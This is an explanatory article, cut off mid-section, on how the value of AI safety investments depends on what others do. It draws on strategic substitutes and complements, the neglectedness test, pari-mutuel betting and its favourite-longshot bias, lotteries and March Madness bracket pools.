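# Choosing AI safety investments that pay off only when others neglect them

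## When the value of safety work depends on what others do

A safety intervention is any measure meant to lower the risk from AI systems, such as a research programme, a safeguard, a security upgrade or a campaign for a new law. The companies that build frontier AI models ("developers") pay for some of this work, and universities, charities and governments pay for much of the rest. How much good an intervention does depends partly on who else is already doing the same thing. Some measures are worth most when no one else has taken them, while others are worth nothing until everyone else takes them too. The theory that separates the two kinds comes from economics and game theory, and most of it long predates the AI industry.

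### Two developers and one measure

Suppose developers A and B are each considering a measure that costs 4 to carry out and brings each of them 10 if it works. They decide separately, without seeing each other's choice.

In the first case, one developer's effort is enough for both. For example, a developer might build a test that catches a dangerous fault in a model and that anyone can copy. If B neglects the test, A gets 10 − 4 = 6 by investing and 0 by doing nothing, so investing is worth +6 to A. If B provides the test, A already gets 10, and building a second test would reduce that to 6, so investing is worth −4.

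Other measures work only if both companies act. One might be a safeguard against a kind of misuse that a determined person could commit with either company's model. If A adopts the safeguard, it pays 4 and gets 10 in return if B has it too, but nothing if B neglects it.

| | Value to A of investing, if one effort is enough | Value to A of investing, if both must act |
|---|---|---|
| B neglects the measure | +6 | −4 |
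| B provides the measure | −4 | +6 |

Both columns use the same cost and benefit. They differ only in the rule that turns efforts into benefits, and changing that rule reverses every sign.

Investments of the first kind are strategic substitutes because each is worth less to its maker the more others make them. Investments of the second kind are strategic complements because each is worth more to its maker the more others make them. (Economists who study shared benefits would call the copied test a best-shot good and the joint safeguard a weakest-link good.) Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer introduced the terms "strategic substitutes" and "strategic complements" in *Multimarket Oligopoly* (1985) to describe firms competing on price or output. The distinction depends on whether more aggressive play by one firm raises or lowers its competitors' marginal profitability, meaning the profit they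 would make from pushing a little harder themselves. They also found that competition on either price or quantity can produce either pattern, depending on the shape of demand. Similarly, a label like "security" or "evaluation" does not determine which column of the table a safety measure belongs in.

When B provides the copied test, A is better off, with 10 instead of the 6 it would have had by paying for the test itself. But the value of A's *own* investment has fallen. Substitutes can therefore benefit everyone and still leave each party with less reason to invest.

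### Best replies and equilibrium

A player's best reply is the choice that benefits it most, given what the others do. In the one-is-enough case, A does best to invest if B neglects and to neglect if B invests. In the both-must-act case, A does best to copy B. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which every player's choice is a best reply to the others', so nobody gains by changing course alone. Nash (1951) defined the idea in *Non-Cooperative Games* and proved that every game with finitely many players and options has at least one equilibrium, provided that players may randomise.

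The one-is-enough game has an equilibrium in which only A invests and another in which only B does. In the both-must-act game, either both invest or neither does. The outcome where neither invests is stable, even though each developer gets 0 when it could have had 6.

A needs to guess what B will do, because the equilibria alone give it little guidance. If each plays its part in the equilibrium where it alone invests, they pay twice for a single test. If each waits for the other, there is no test. Nash called a game "solvable" only if players can combine their parts from different equilibria and still reach an equilibrium, and neither of these games qualifies.

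Let *p* be the probability, in A's estimate, that B will invest. The expected value to A of investing is then

- 6 − 10*p* if one effort is enough, which is positive when *p* is below 60%;
- 10*p* − 4 if both must act, which is positive when *p* is above 40%.

If A thinks B has a 20% chance of investing, A should invest in the copied test (+4) and skip the joint safeguard (−2). At 80%, A should do the opposite. Near 50%, it hardly matters which payoff rule applies, because at 50% both investments are worth +1. A forecast of what others will do is therefore useful only if it is fairly far from 50% and A knows which payoff rule applies.

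The one-is-enough game has a third equilibrium, in which each developer invests with probability 60%. It is the only equilibrium in which the two behave alike, so it is a natural prediction for similar companies that have no way to settle who goes first. Both invest 36% of the time, and 16% of the time neither does, even though either would gladly have funded the measure alone. This result depends on Nash's explicit assumption that the players act without communicating or collaborating. Two developers who can talk to each other may do better.

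Many real situations mix the two patterns. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* illustrates this with a soldier at the Battle of Delium, in a reading of Plato that it concedes is probably anachronistic. The soldier's staying changes the result only if the others are nearly enough to hold the line. If the line will hold without him or break whatever he does, he risks his life for nothing by staying, and the risk is greater if it breaks. An extra researcher may likewise matter most in a medium-sized field, because a lone pioneer has no colleagues to build on the work and the thousandth entrant repeats what others have done.

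### A current case: model providers and their customers

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, gives a worked model of substitutes in today's AI market. One provider sells access to a language model, and several competing firms build products on it; his example is travel agencies with a customer-service chatbot that might hand out unqualified legal advice. Both the provider and the firms can pay for extra safety training data. The provider's *n* data points help every firm, but they fit each firm's task imperfectly, so they count only as *n*^ρ, with ρ between 0 and 1. A firm's own data count in full. Each firm has a target level *k*ₘ beyond which more safety data would cost it more than the accidents they prevent, and it collects

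*k** = max(0, *k*ₘ − *n*^ρ).

In an invented example, the target is 100 and ρ = 0.5. If the provider supplies 2,500 data points, they count as 50 and the firm collects the other 50. If the provider supplies 6,400, they count as 80 and the firm collects 20. At 10,000, the firm stops collecting. The provider has quadrupled its contribution from 2,500 to 10,000, but the chatbot is no safer. It becomes safer only if the provider supplies more than 10,000.

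The firms' investments are substitutes for the provider's but not for one another, since in the simplified version of the model that Tsoy solves, no firm's spending depends on what its competitors spend. So even within one market, whether investments are substitutes can depend on which two actors are compared. The model is theoretical and uses no data on actual firms. It covers everyday failures such as toxic output and bad advice, and Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophic risks.

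### Average return, marginal value and neglectedness

Marginal value should guide the choice between interventions. It is the extra value that one more unit of effort adds, given what others already do. The tempting alternative is average return, the total value an option has produced so far divided by all the effort spent on it.

The two-developer example shows how much the average return can differ from the return on a single investment. If both developers invest, the total benefit is 20 in either game, and the average return is 10 per investment. In the one-is-enough game, the first investment produces all 20 and the second adds nothing. In the both-must-act game, the first produces nothing by itself and the second adds all 20. A prospective investor therefore can't tell from the average how much their own investment would add.

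Philanthropic funders have a standard test for estimating marginal value, based on importance, tractability and neglectedness. According to the EA Forum, an effective altruism discussion site, Holden Karnofsky developed the test around 2013 at GiveWell Labs. That project became Open Philanthropy and is now called Coefficient Giving. Neglectedness is how little effort an option receives from others relative to its importance and tractability. Coefficient Giving says that, "all else equal", it favours causes that get less attention from others, particularly from other major philanthropists.

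Owen Cotton-Barratt turned the test into arithmetic in late 2014 for the careers charity 80,000 Hours. Each criterion becomes a ratio:

- importance = good done ÷ % of the problem solved
- tractability = % of the problem solved ÷ % increase in resources
- neglectedness = % increase in resources ÷ extra dollar

Multiplying the three factors cancels the middle terms and leaves the good done per extra dollar. Suppose solving a problem completely is worth 1,000 units and each 1% increase in resources solves 0.1% of it. If others spend $100 million a year, an extra $1 million is a 1% increase and does 1 unit of good. If others spend $10 billion, the same $1 million does 0.01 units. Spending on real problems does differ this much. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* puts annual spending at about $300 billion on global health and under $100 million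 on factory farming. Because the gap is so wide, the charity scores neglectedness on a logarithmic scale.

The example held tractability fixed while spending rose a hundredfold. This assumes that every doubling of effort solves the same share of the problem, so each further dollar does less than the one before. That is roughly right for strategic substitutes but can be badly wrong for complements. If a safeguard works only when both developers install it and neither has, it would get the highest score for neglectedness, yet the first developer to install it alone would lose 4. The formula still holds, because tractability for a lone investor is zero and so is the product. People go wrong when they score the three criteria separately and count neglect in an option's favour whatever the payoff rule.

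### Who decides, and what they want

The example gave both developers the same aim. The people who decide about AI safety work have different ones.

Developers respond partly to commercial pressure. In Tsoy's model, the provider invests in safety because it can then charge customers more, but it may still invest too little because the fees return only part of the benefit. *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, an essay from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, distinguishes two kinds of developer. One shares the safety advocate's worries but is racing a rival it considers worse. The other cares much less and makes concessions under pressure. This second kind will choose measures that satisfy whoever is applying the pressure, such as regulators, outside assessors or its own uneasy staff, and these may not be the measures that reduce risk the most.

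Outside researchers also want lower risk, often sincerely, but their careers depend on credit for being first or being cited. Funders such as Coefficient Giving look for gaps. Governments can set a minimum that everyone must meet. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models how the maker of a general-purpose model, and then the specialist who adapts it, respond to such a minimum. A minimum also has drawbacks, and in Tsoy's model a very strict one can drive the provider out of the market.

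These differences change what counts as a good investment. If the copied test still costs 4 but brings each developer only 3, neither will pay for it, because 3 − 4 is a loss. Together they would gain 6, so a funder who counts both benefits should pay for the test. At the original benefit of 10, one of the developers might well have bought the test anyway, in which case the funder's 4 saves a company money and makes nobody safer. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium*, a post from September 2026, similarly argues that present-day safety funding may often add little when it supports work close to what AI companies already have commercial reasons to do.

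A shortage of people also doesn't prove that the next hire would add much. In the Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) estimates that the staff working on AI safety might all fit on one transatlantic flight. Even if that rough estimate is right, it only measures how much effort there is. The value of one more hire depends on the task, what the companies would have done without that hire, and whether the work needs partners who aren't there yet.

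A developer, researcher or funder who suspects that others are neglecting something therefore has to decide how far to depart from the crowd. The answer depends on how rewards are distributed. An unpopular choice earns different rewards in a pari-mutuel pool, where those who backed the winner divide all the stakes, in a contest that rewards only the best entry, and in a field that shares out credit for a discovery. The developer, researcher or funder also has to work out which safety interventions behave like the copied test and which like the joint safeguard. Finally, because the whole calculation depends on *p*, they have to estimate what others will neglect, and whether those others will go on neglecting it once someone else has started.

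## Payouts shared in proportion to stakes

In pari-mutuel betting, a racetrack pools all the bets on a race, keeps a percentage as its fee, and divides the rest among the people who backed the winner, in proportion to their stakes. The track does not choose the odds. *High-Roller Impact* (Bayraktar and Munk, 2016) credits Oller with devising the rule for horse racing in the late 1800s, and puts worldwide pari-mutuel betting on horses at about €75 billion in 2014. Several large lotteries divide some of their prizes in the same way.

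Whelan (2026), in *Pari-Mutuel Betting Markets and the Favourite-Longshot Bias*, gives an example of how a winning bet pays less when more money is on the winner. Bettors stake $1,000 on a race and the track keeps 10%, which leaves $900 to pay out. Each winning dollar collects $2 if $450 was bet on the winner, but only $1.50 if $600 was.

### Probability divided by crowd share

Let *T* be the total pool, *X*ᵢ the amount staked on option *i*, and *p*ᵢ the probability that option *i* wins. Ignore the fee for now. If option *i* wins, each unit staked on it collects *T* ÷ *X*ᵢ, so

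expected return per unit = *p*ᵢ × *T* ÷ *X*ᵢ.

*X*ᵢ ÷ *T* is the option's crowd share, so this is the probability divided by the crowd share. A bet with a ratio of 1 breaks even. A bettor whose stake is too small to move the pool should back the option with the highest ratio.

Suppose the pool holds 100 units. The favourite has a 60% chance of winning and 75 units staked on it, a middling option has a 30% chance and 20 units, and a long shot has a 10% chance and 5 units. On average, a tiny extra stake returns 0.80 per unit on the favourite, 1.50 on the middling option and 2.00 on the long shot.

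The best bet here is also the least popular one, but that depends on the stakes. If the stakes were 75, 15 and 10, the middling option would return 2.00 and the long shot would only break even. If they were 45, 35 and 20, the favourite would return 1.33 and the other two would lose money, so the favourite would be the neglected option even though it had the most money on it.

For small bettors, stakes on the same option are strategic substitutes. If someone else adds 5 units to the long shot in the original pool, the return on another tiny stake there drops from 2.00 to 1.05. Stakes on different options are complements, because each enlarges the pool without adding to the winning stakes that share it if the other option wins. If the 5 units go on the favourite instead, the long shot's return rises to 2.10. A contrarian therefore gains when the crowd bets even more on an option it already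 overrates.

That gain comes entirely from other bettors, since a pool without a fee pays out exactly what people put in. But a safety intervention can create a new benefit, so the pari-mutuel rule fits its rewards only when people share a roughly fixed amount of something, such as a prize budget or public attention.

### When there are no bargains

Suppose many small bettors all know the true probabilities and care only about expected return (economists call them risk-neutral). Whenever one option has a higher ratio than the others, they put their money there, which raises its crowd share and lowers its ratio. They stop only when all the ratios are equal. Because the probabilities and the crowd shares each add up to 1, the common ratio must be 1, so every option's crowd share must equal its probability.

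In the example, the stakes would settle at 60, 30 and 10. The long shot would attract one-sixth as much money as the favourite but would not be neglected. Likewise, a research field may be nearly empty because it has little chance of producing anything.

Whelan calls a pari-mutuel market efficient if the crowd's shares match the probabilities in this way, and remarks that such a match would take a bit of a coincidence. If the track keeps a fraction *t*, every bet in an efficient pool returns an average of 1 − *t* per unit staked, so a well-informed bettor who wanted only money would not bet. Real pools must therefore include people who enjoy betting or who think they know better than the crowd.

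### When bettors disagree

Eisenberg and Gale (1959), in *Consensus of Subjective Probabilities*, modeled bettors who hold different beliefs. Each bettor spends all of a fixed budget, betting only on the options with the highest ratio of the bettor's own probability to the crowd share. If each option has at least one bettor who gives it some chance, there is exactly one set of crowd shares at which nobody wants to move their money.

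Bettors can reach the same equilibrium without solving any equations. Brown and Lin (2012), in *Racetrack Betting and Consensus of Subjective Probabilities*, model bettors who are drawn at random from a population, arrive one at a time, and each put a dollar on whatever looks best at the current odds. They prove that the crowd shares converge to that equilibrium.

In a race with two horses and two bettors, Ann has 60% of the money and gives the first horse a 90% chance of winning. Ben has the other 40% and gives it a 30% chance. In equilibrium, Ann bets everything on the first horse and Ben bets everything on the second, so the first horse's crowd share is 60%. Ann expects 1.50 back per unit staked (0.9 ÷ 0.6) and Ben expects 1.75 (0.7 ÷ 0.4), so both think their bets are favorable, though at least one of them is wrong.

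The crowd share is a kind of consensus weighted by money, but it differs from the average belief. The budget-weighted average probability for the first horse is 66%. If Ann lowers her estimate from 90% to 70%, that average falls to 54%, but neither bettor moves any money, so the crowd share stays at 60%. Stakes show which side people have taken, but much less about how sure they are. Similarly, a funder who thinks a line of safety research is neglected may just disagree with the people who passed it over, and needs some reason to trust its own estimate above theirs.

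### How a large bettor erodes its own advantage

The ratio of probability to crowd share gives the return on a stake too small to matter. Anyone who adds a larger stake *x* also has to share the winnings with their own money. The return per unit becomes

*p*ᵢ × (*T* + *x*) ÷ (*X*ᵢ + *x*).

The table applies this to the pool of 100 units, with the whole extra stake on one option.

| Option | Probability | Existing stake | Return per unit, tiny stake | Return per unit, 1 unit | Return per unit, 5 units |
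|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite | 0.6 | 75 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Middling option | 0.3 | 20 | 1.50 | 1.44 | 1.26 |
| Long shot | 0.1 | 5 | 2.00 | 1.68 | 1.05 |

The long shot is still the best choice for one unit, but it barely breaks even for five. New money erases an option's advantage faster when little is already staked on it. Five units double the money on the long shot, which nearly halves its payout per unit, but they raise the money on the middling option by only a quarter. Both options return about 1.37 at 2.5 units, and the middling option is better beyond that.

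A bettor with five units does better still by splitting them, with about 3.3 on the middling option and 1.7 on the long shot, for an average return of about 1.43 per unit staked. With no limit on the stake, the bettor does best by staking about 10.3 units, 7.4 on the middling option and 2.9 on the long shot. Roughly doubling the stake in this way raises the expected profit only from about 2.1 units to about 2.7. The final crowd shares are then roughly 68%, 25% and 7%, while the true probabilities are 60%, 30% and 10%. A profit-seeking bettor who knows the truth corrects only part of the crowd's error, because correcting all of it would eliminate the profit.

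Bayraktar and Munk study this effect in a model with two possible outcomes, a crowd of bettors who are each too small to affect the odds, and one large bettor with its own estimate of the probabilities. Small bettors who see a profit stake everything they have. The large bettor holds back. Suppose the crowd has staked *d*₁ on outcome 1 and *d*₂ on outcome 2, the large bettor gives outcome 1 probability *q*, and the track pays out a fraction *κ* of the pool. If the odds on outcome 1 look favourable after the fee, the large bettor's best stake is

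√(*κq* *d*₁*d*₂ ÷ (1 − *κq*)) − *d*₁,

or its whole budget if it cannot afford that much. Bayraktar and Munk credit the formula to Isaacs. To try it on the example, treat the middling option as outcome 1 and lump the other two together, so that *d*₁ is 20, *d*₂ is 80 and *q* is 0.3. Without a fee the best stake is about 6.2. A 10% fee cuts it to about 4.3 and roughly halves the expected profit.

In one of Bayraktar and Munk's numerical cases, the large bettor's winnings come at the small bettors' expense. In another, nearly all the small bettors agree and the large bettor takes the other side, which improves the small bettors' odds and so raises their expected profit. When the race is close, even a fairly accurate large bettor may back the wrong outcome, which benefits the small bettors. These are constructed cases, and the model assumes that everyone can foresee the small bettors' total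 stakes.

Actual bettors can't foresee their payouts so easily, because payouts depend on the pool when betting closes. *Parimutuel betting markets* (Ziemba, 2020) reports that tracks record more than half of the money only after the race has started. Suppose a bettor puts one unit on the long shot, expecting a return of 1.68, and someone else then adds five. The expected return falls to 0.96, so the bet now loses money on average. A bettor therefore has to predict how neglected an option will be at the close.

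### Spreading effort over several fronts

A bettor's share of the payout on an option is *x* ÷ (*X*ᵢ + *x*), their own stake over the total. Economists use the same expression for contests in which rivals spend effort to win a prize. It is the simplest case of the Tullock contest success function, which turns the efforts *x* and *y* of two rivals into a chance of winning (or a share of the prize) for the first of them:

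*x*^*r* ÷ (*x*^*r* + *y*^*r*).

The exponent *r* measures how strongly the contest rewards a lead. If one side spends 60 and the other 40, the bigger spender gets 60% when *r* is 1, as in a pari-mutuel pool, and 77% when *r* is 3. As *r* grows without limit, the bigger spender's share approaches 100%.

In an ordinary Tullock contest, the prize is set from outside and contestants don't recover their effort, whereas bettors' own stakes make up the prize. This difference disappears once a bettor has decided how much to stake in total. Adding five units makes the pool 105 however the bettor divides them, so the bettor is in effect competing in three contests, for prizes worth 63, 31.5 and 10.5 on average, against existing stakes of 75, 20 and 5.

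The best allocation equalises marginal value across the fronts that receive anything. At the split of 3.3 and 1.7, the last bit of effort returns about 1.16 per unit on either front. The bettor's average return is still higher on the long shot (1.56) than on the middling option (1.35), so someone who followed the averages would move more onto the long shot and end up worse off. A bettor with less than about 0.8 of a unit does best to put it all on the long shot, and a bettor with more does best to split it between the two.

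These gains depend on the existing efforts being badly placed. If only two rivals, with equal strength and equal budgets, compete for prizes of 60, 30 and 10, each does best by dividing its effort 60:30:10. Neither then neglects a prize in a way the other could exploit.

Sometimes the fronts have no separate prizes, and the reward depends on how many each side wins. Fan, Kuang and Lu (2026), in *Generalized Multidimensional Contests with Asymmetric Players*, analyse two such rivals, for example firms competing on several technologies at once. In any equilibrium where neither randomises, both spread their effort evenly across the fronts, even if effort costs one of them more, because returns diminish on each front. Suppose *r* equals 1 and a rival puts 1 unit of effort into each of two fronts. Doing the same wins one front on average, while putting both units into a single front wins only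 two-thirds of a front on average.

Fan and colleagues guarantee such an equilibrium for every prize rule they allow that treats the two sides alike only if *r* is small enough, which with three fronts means at most 1/2. Above that limit, a weaker rival may prefer to withdraw, and the even spread may no longer be an equilibrium. They contrast their model with Colonel Blotto games, where each battlefield has its own prize and a limited budget forces players to choose among battlefields. The three-option bet is closer to a Blotto game.

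### Racetracks: the neglected favourite

Betting pools are a good way to check this because a bet, unlike a share in a company, has a definite end at which everyone learns what it was worth (Thaler and Ziemba 1988, *Anomalies*). Bettors also get quick, repeated feedback, which should help them learn.

Whelan describes how the psychologist Richard Griffith compared the odds at American racetracks with the results in 1949 and found that each horse's share of the money bet closely followed its actual chance of winning. But favourites won somewhat more often than their shares implied, and long shots won less often, so the crowd was betting too little on favourites and too much on long shots. Later researchers found the same pattern in many places, and economists call it the favourite-longshot bias.

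The bias can be large. In Californian data that Ziemba and a colleague published in 1986, bets on the strongest favourites (those paying at most $3 of profit on a $10 stake) earned about 3% after the track's fee. The fair odds on a 100-to-1 horse were about 700 to 1, so a dollar bet on it returned about 14 cents on average, and the horses with the least money on them were the worst bets.

Thaler and Ziemba suggest that people may overbet long shots because a win gives more bragging rights, because staking $50 to win $10 hardly seems worth the trouble, and because they overrate small chances. Others have argued that bettors enjoy risk. *Explaining the Favorite-Longshot Bias* (Snowberg and Wolfers, 2010) tested whether love of risk or misjudged probabilities could also explain bets on combinations of horses, such as picking the first two finishers. The evidence favoured misjudged probabilities.

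Whelan prefers an explanation from a 1977 paper by Mukhtar Ali, in which disagreement alone pushes money towards the unlikely outcome, even when bettors' average estimate is exactly right. Suppose the favourite in a two-horse race has a 90% chance of winning and bettors' estimates are spread evenly between 80% and 100%. If the favourite's crowd share were 90%, only the half of bettors with estimates above 90% would back it, and its share would fall to 50%. The shares instead settle at about 83% for the favourite and 17% for the long shot. With no fee, the favourite then returns an average of 1.08 per unit staked and the long shot 0.60.

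*Surprised by the Parimutuel Odds?* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2008) adds a role for private information. If many bettors act at the same moment on separate private hints, a large final share of the bets is evidence in the horse's favor, but bettors see it too late to use it. *Parallax and Tax* (2019) compares tracks and finds that the size of the bias varies with the accuracy of the predictions each track publishes before betting starts. A general taste for risk would not easily explain that variation. These causes may well operate together.

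The bias also varies by country, type of bet and period. Ziemba reports that researchers found no such bias in Hong Kong or Japan. In bets that require picking six winners in a row, American bettors back too many favourites, so less popular horses offer better value. In more recent data, favourites still lose less than long shots but no longer earn a profit.

The track's fee helps explain how a bias can survive among people who know about it. If the track keeps 15%, a horse with a 60% chance of winning is not worth backing until its share of the bets drops below 51%. Between 51% and 60%, the horse is neglected, but nobody can profitably correct that. Professional syndicates now compete for the profitable bets that remain, often with rebates on their fees. Ziemba describes a six-month period in which his system, first published in the 1980s, lost 7% on its bets and made money only because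 of a 9% rebate.

### Lotteries: unpopular numbers

All numbers in a lottery are equally likely to be drawn, so the best ones to choose are those that the fewest other people have chosen. Players favour birthdays and lucky numbers. Ziemba and colleagues studied a Canadian lottery in which players pick six numbers out of 49. Players chose 7 almost 50% more often than the average number, while the twelve least popular numbers, including 32, 29, 40 and 39, attracted 15–30% fewer players than average.

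An average ticket in Ziemba's model returns 45 cents on the dollar. A ticket with six numbers that are each about 18% less popular than average would return nearly $1.50, because the effects of the six numbers multiply. Players of a Maryland lottery once picked 1-2-3-4-5-6 over 2,000 times as often as the average combination. It had a one in 3.8 million chance of coming up, and each winner would have collected $193.50.

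A bet can become more neglected as its prize grows. In a British Columbia lottery with only 658,008 combinations, unclaimed jackpots rolled over into the next draw, but ticket sales fell as the jackpot rose because the public had decided that nobody could win. A syndicate could have bought every combination, though if two syndicates had done so, they would have had to share the jackpot.

An ordinary player can do little with an expected return of $1.50 on the dollar. MacLean, Ziemba and Blazenko calculated in 1992 that a player who kept each stake small enough could be almost certain of multiplying their money tenfold before losing half of it, but that this would take millions of years on average. A player who staked more would probably go broke before winning. The expected-return formula suits only someone who can afford a great many independent long shots.

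## Contests that pay only the best entry

In most contests, unlike in a lottery, an option is unpopular partly because it is less likely to win. An entrant has to weigh that lower chance of winning against the benefit of sharing the prize with fewer people.

### One match and one prize

Suppose an office pool offers a single prize for naming the winner of a match. Everyone who picks correctly shares the prize equally, and if nobody does, it is not awarded. The favourite has a 70% chance of winning, and each rival independently has a 90% chance of picking the favourite.

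If an entrant's pick wins and *K* of the *N* rivals made the same pick, the entrant collects 1/(1 + *K*) of the prize. When each rival makes that pick with probability *q*, the average share is

E[1/(1 + *K*)] = (1 − (1 − *q*)^(*N*+1)) ÷ ((*N* + 1)*q*).

To see why, suppose each of the *N* + 1 entrants independently makes the pick with probability *q*. At least one of them makes it with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)^(*N*+1). If the pick wins, those who made it split one prize, so each entrant's expected share is that probability divided by *N* + 1. Only entrants who made the pick can collect, so the expected share of an entrant who has already made it is 1/*q* times as large.

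Against one rival, the favourite is worth 0.7 × 0.55 = 0.385 of the prize and the underdog 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.285. The favourite is worth more because it wins more than twice as often and a single rival can take at most half the prize. Against ten rivals, someone who picks the favourite shares with nine others on average, compared with one for the underdog. This makes the underdog worth 0.187 of the prize and the favourite 0.071.

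The last two columns of the table suppose that every entrant pays $1 into the prize, so that it grows with the field.

| Rivals | Favourite, share of prize | Underdog, share of prize | Favourite, return per $1 | Underdog, return per $1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.385 | 0.285 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.259 | 0.271 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 0.071 | 0.187 | 0.78 | 2.06 |
| 100 | 0.008 | 0.030 | 0.78 | 3.00 |

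The underdog pulls ahead once there are two rivals, and its advantage grows as more join. In a large field, the returns approach probability divided by crowd share, as in a pari-mutuel pool, which gives 0.3 ÷ 0.1 = 3.00 for the underdog and 0.7 ÷ 0.9 = 0.78 for the favourite. That formula would be badly wrong against a single rival, where the underdog returns 0.57.

Picking differently from rivals has no value by itself. If the ten rivals picked the favourite 70% of the time instead of 90%, the favourite and the underdog would each be worth about 0.09 of the prize, with the favourite very slightly ahead. The underdog is the better pick in the original example because rivals choose the favourite too often, even though it is a sensible choice.

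### How far sensible rivals spread out

Unlike the rivals in that example, the entrants in Molina's (2019) *Analysis of a Poisson-picking symmetric winners-take-all game with randomized payoffs* respond to one another. In the paper's opening example, three friends each put one unit into a pot and pick the winner of a match in which the favourite has a 60% chance. Those who pick correctly split the pot, and if all three are wrong, they get their money back.

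If two friends back the favourite, the third gains nothing by joining them, because all three just recover their stakes. Backing the underdog instead earns 0.4 × 3 − 1 = 0.2 on average. More generally, when all the others back the favourite, the underdog is the better pick if its chance of winning exceeds the favourite's chance divided by the number of other players. With ten others, an underdog needs a chance of only about 9%.

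With two players, the favourite is always the best choice under these rules. With three, always picking the favourite is no longer an equilibrium. Under Molina's formula, each player picks it 80% of the time with three players and about 68% with four. Molina conjectures that this share approaches the favourite's actual chance of winning, here 60%, as the group grows. If so, most of the shift away from the favourite comes from the first few additional players.

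He then lets the friends bet on which team in a league will score the most goals, with each team scoring at random around its own average rate. In his simulations, players move first from the best team to the second-best, and only later to the third. When each team's scoring rate is 80% of the one above it, the third team attracts nobody until there are four players. When each rate is 65% of the one above, even five players ignore the third team. Competition makes the next-best option worth trying long before it does the same for a hopeless one. (An extreme version of the pressure to differ is a lottery won by the lowest number that nobody else has chosen.)

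### Tournament pools

The best-known contests of this kind accompany March Madness, the American college basketball tournament in which 64 teams play 63 knockout games. Before the tournament starts, each entrant fills in a "bracket" that predicts the winner of every game, and the bracket with the most points wins. Correct picks usually earn more points in later rounds. The sports network ESPN, for example, awards 10 points for each correct pick in the first round and doubles that in each later round, up to 320 for the champion.

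A pick that everyone shares doesn't help anyone win such a pool, even when it is right, because it adds the same points to every score. In ESPN's 2015 contest, 48% of the 11 million entrants chose Kentucky as champion (Clair 2016, *How much math do you need to win your March Madness pool?*). Even if Kentucky had won, each of them would have had to outscore more than five million people on the other games.

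Clair and Letscher (2007), in *Optimal Strategies for Sports Betting Pools*, built a model to find the picks with the highest expected return. It treats each game as the toss of a weighted coin, with weights that can come from seedings, betting odds or computer ratings. It simulates opponents' picks the same way, using the public's picks as weights. If 80% of the public expects a team to win a game, a simulated opponent picks that team with probability 0.8. Large internet pools publish these percentages before entries close. Clair says he knows nobody who picks at random like this, but the simulated brackets have nearly the same distribution of scores as real ones.

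The usual alternative is to maximise the expected score. Edward Kaplan and Stanley Garstka had already devised an algorithm for this, which mostly picks the higher-ranked teams. The strategies in *Optimal Strategies for Sports Betting Pools* earn far higher expected returns than picks chosen for score or for the number of correct predictions, often by orders of magnitude. Clair estimates that they improve the chance of winning a big internet pool by a factor of 100 to 1,000.

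The winning brackets have mostly favourites in the first two rounds, one or two surprises among the last four teams, and a strong champion that isn't the public's clear favourite. They differ from the crowd mainly in the games where the public's picks are most concentrated and the most points are available.

Real entrants tend to do the reverse. Teams seeded fifth beat teams seeded twelfth about 65% of the time, and psychologists have found that people who know such a rate try to predict the right number of upsets, even though they can't tell which games will be upsets. Picking upsets at random 35% of the time gets only 0.65² + 0.35², or about 55%, of these games right, compared with 65% for always picking the fifth seed. Clair and Letscher's brackets never pick an upset in these games.

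Metrick (1996), in *March madness?*, compared entrants' picks for champion in actual pools with the chances implied by the betting market and found that entrants picked the favourites too often. He also found a "hometown" effect, in which entrants picked the local team too often. National data can therefore mislead someone estimating rivals' picks, because a team that looks neglected nationally may be the most popular choice in their office pool.

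Clair and Letscher calculated the gains they report, and the calculations depend on having the right probabilities for both the games and the opponents. Even a thousandfold improvement on odds of one in 11 million leaves odds of about one in 11,000. The tournament takes place once a year, and Clair expects the strategy to take thousands of years to pay off.

### Entering several brackets

An entrant with several entries can cover more possibilities and should avoid competing against itself. The Los Angeles Times (1993) gave an example with two bettors, Nancy and Tim, and one evenly matched game that neither knows more about than the other. Nancy puts a dollar on each team, and Tim puts a dollar on one of them. If Tim's team wins, he and Nancy split the $3 pot. If it loses, Nancy takes it all. On average, Nancy collects $2.25 for her $2, and Tim collects 75 cents for his dollar.

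Brill, Wyner and Barnett (2024), in *Entropy-Based Strategies for Multi-Bracket Pools*, work out how varied a larger set of entries should be. They start with a simplified tournament in which entrants guess a string of 63 random digits, each a one or a zero. If each digit has a 75% chance of being a one, a guess of all ones gets about 47 digits right on average. A random guess with about 75% ones gets only about 39, because most of its zeros are in the wrong places.

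With one entry, it is therefore best to guess all ones, even though the true string almost certainly contains many zeros. Submitting that string a hundred times would add nothing, but a hundred varied guesses will probably include one with many of its zeros in the right places. Brill and colleagues find that the entries should become more random as their number increases, until they are about as random as the true string. Likewise, a funder who can back only one research project may be right to choose differently from one who can back fifty, even if they agree on every project's prospects.

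They apply the same approach to the "pick six" bet, in which a bettor must name the winners of six races. In their simulation, the public buys 25,000 tickets at $1 each, the track keeps 5%, and $500,000 is left over from earlier pools that nobody won. Buying many tickets with the right amount of variety is very profitable. However, much of the profit comes from the leftover money, and they assume the bettor knows every horse's true chance of winning.

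Brill and colleagues also recommend more varied entries when opponents' entries are more varied, which seems to conflict with avoiding the crowd. This is partly because of how they score the digit-guessing game. They maximise the chance of not losing, so a tie for first place counts as much as an outright win. If all the opponents submit 63 ones, copying them guarantees a tie and so gets the best possible score. If the prize were split, an entrant who tied with a hundred identical entries would get only about a hundredth of it.

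### Choosing how much risk to take

An entrant in a betting pool stands out by predicting something that others don't, but in a contest over performance, standing out often means attempting something harder. In *How competition propels scientific risk-taking*, Gross and Bergstrom (2025) model scientists who compete for a limited number of jobs, awards or places in leading journals.

In the model, *N* scientists compete for *K* equal prizes. Each chooses a project with some probability *p* of success. Riskier projects are worth more if they succeed, and failed projects are worth nothing. The prizes go to the most valuable successes, so a scientist wins if the project succeeds and fewer than *K* rivals succeed with something riskier. The expected payoff is

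*p* × (probability that fewer than *K* rivals succeed with riskier projects).

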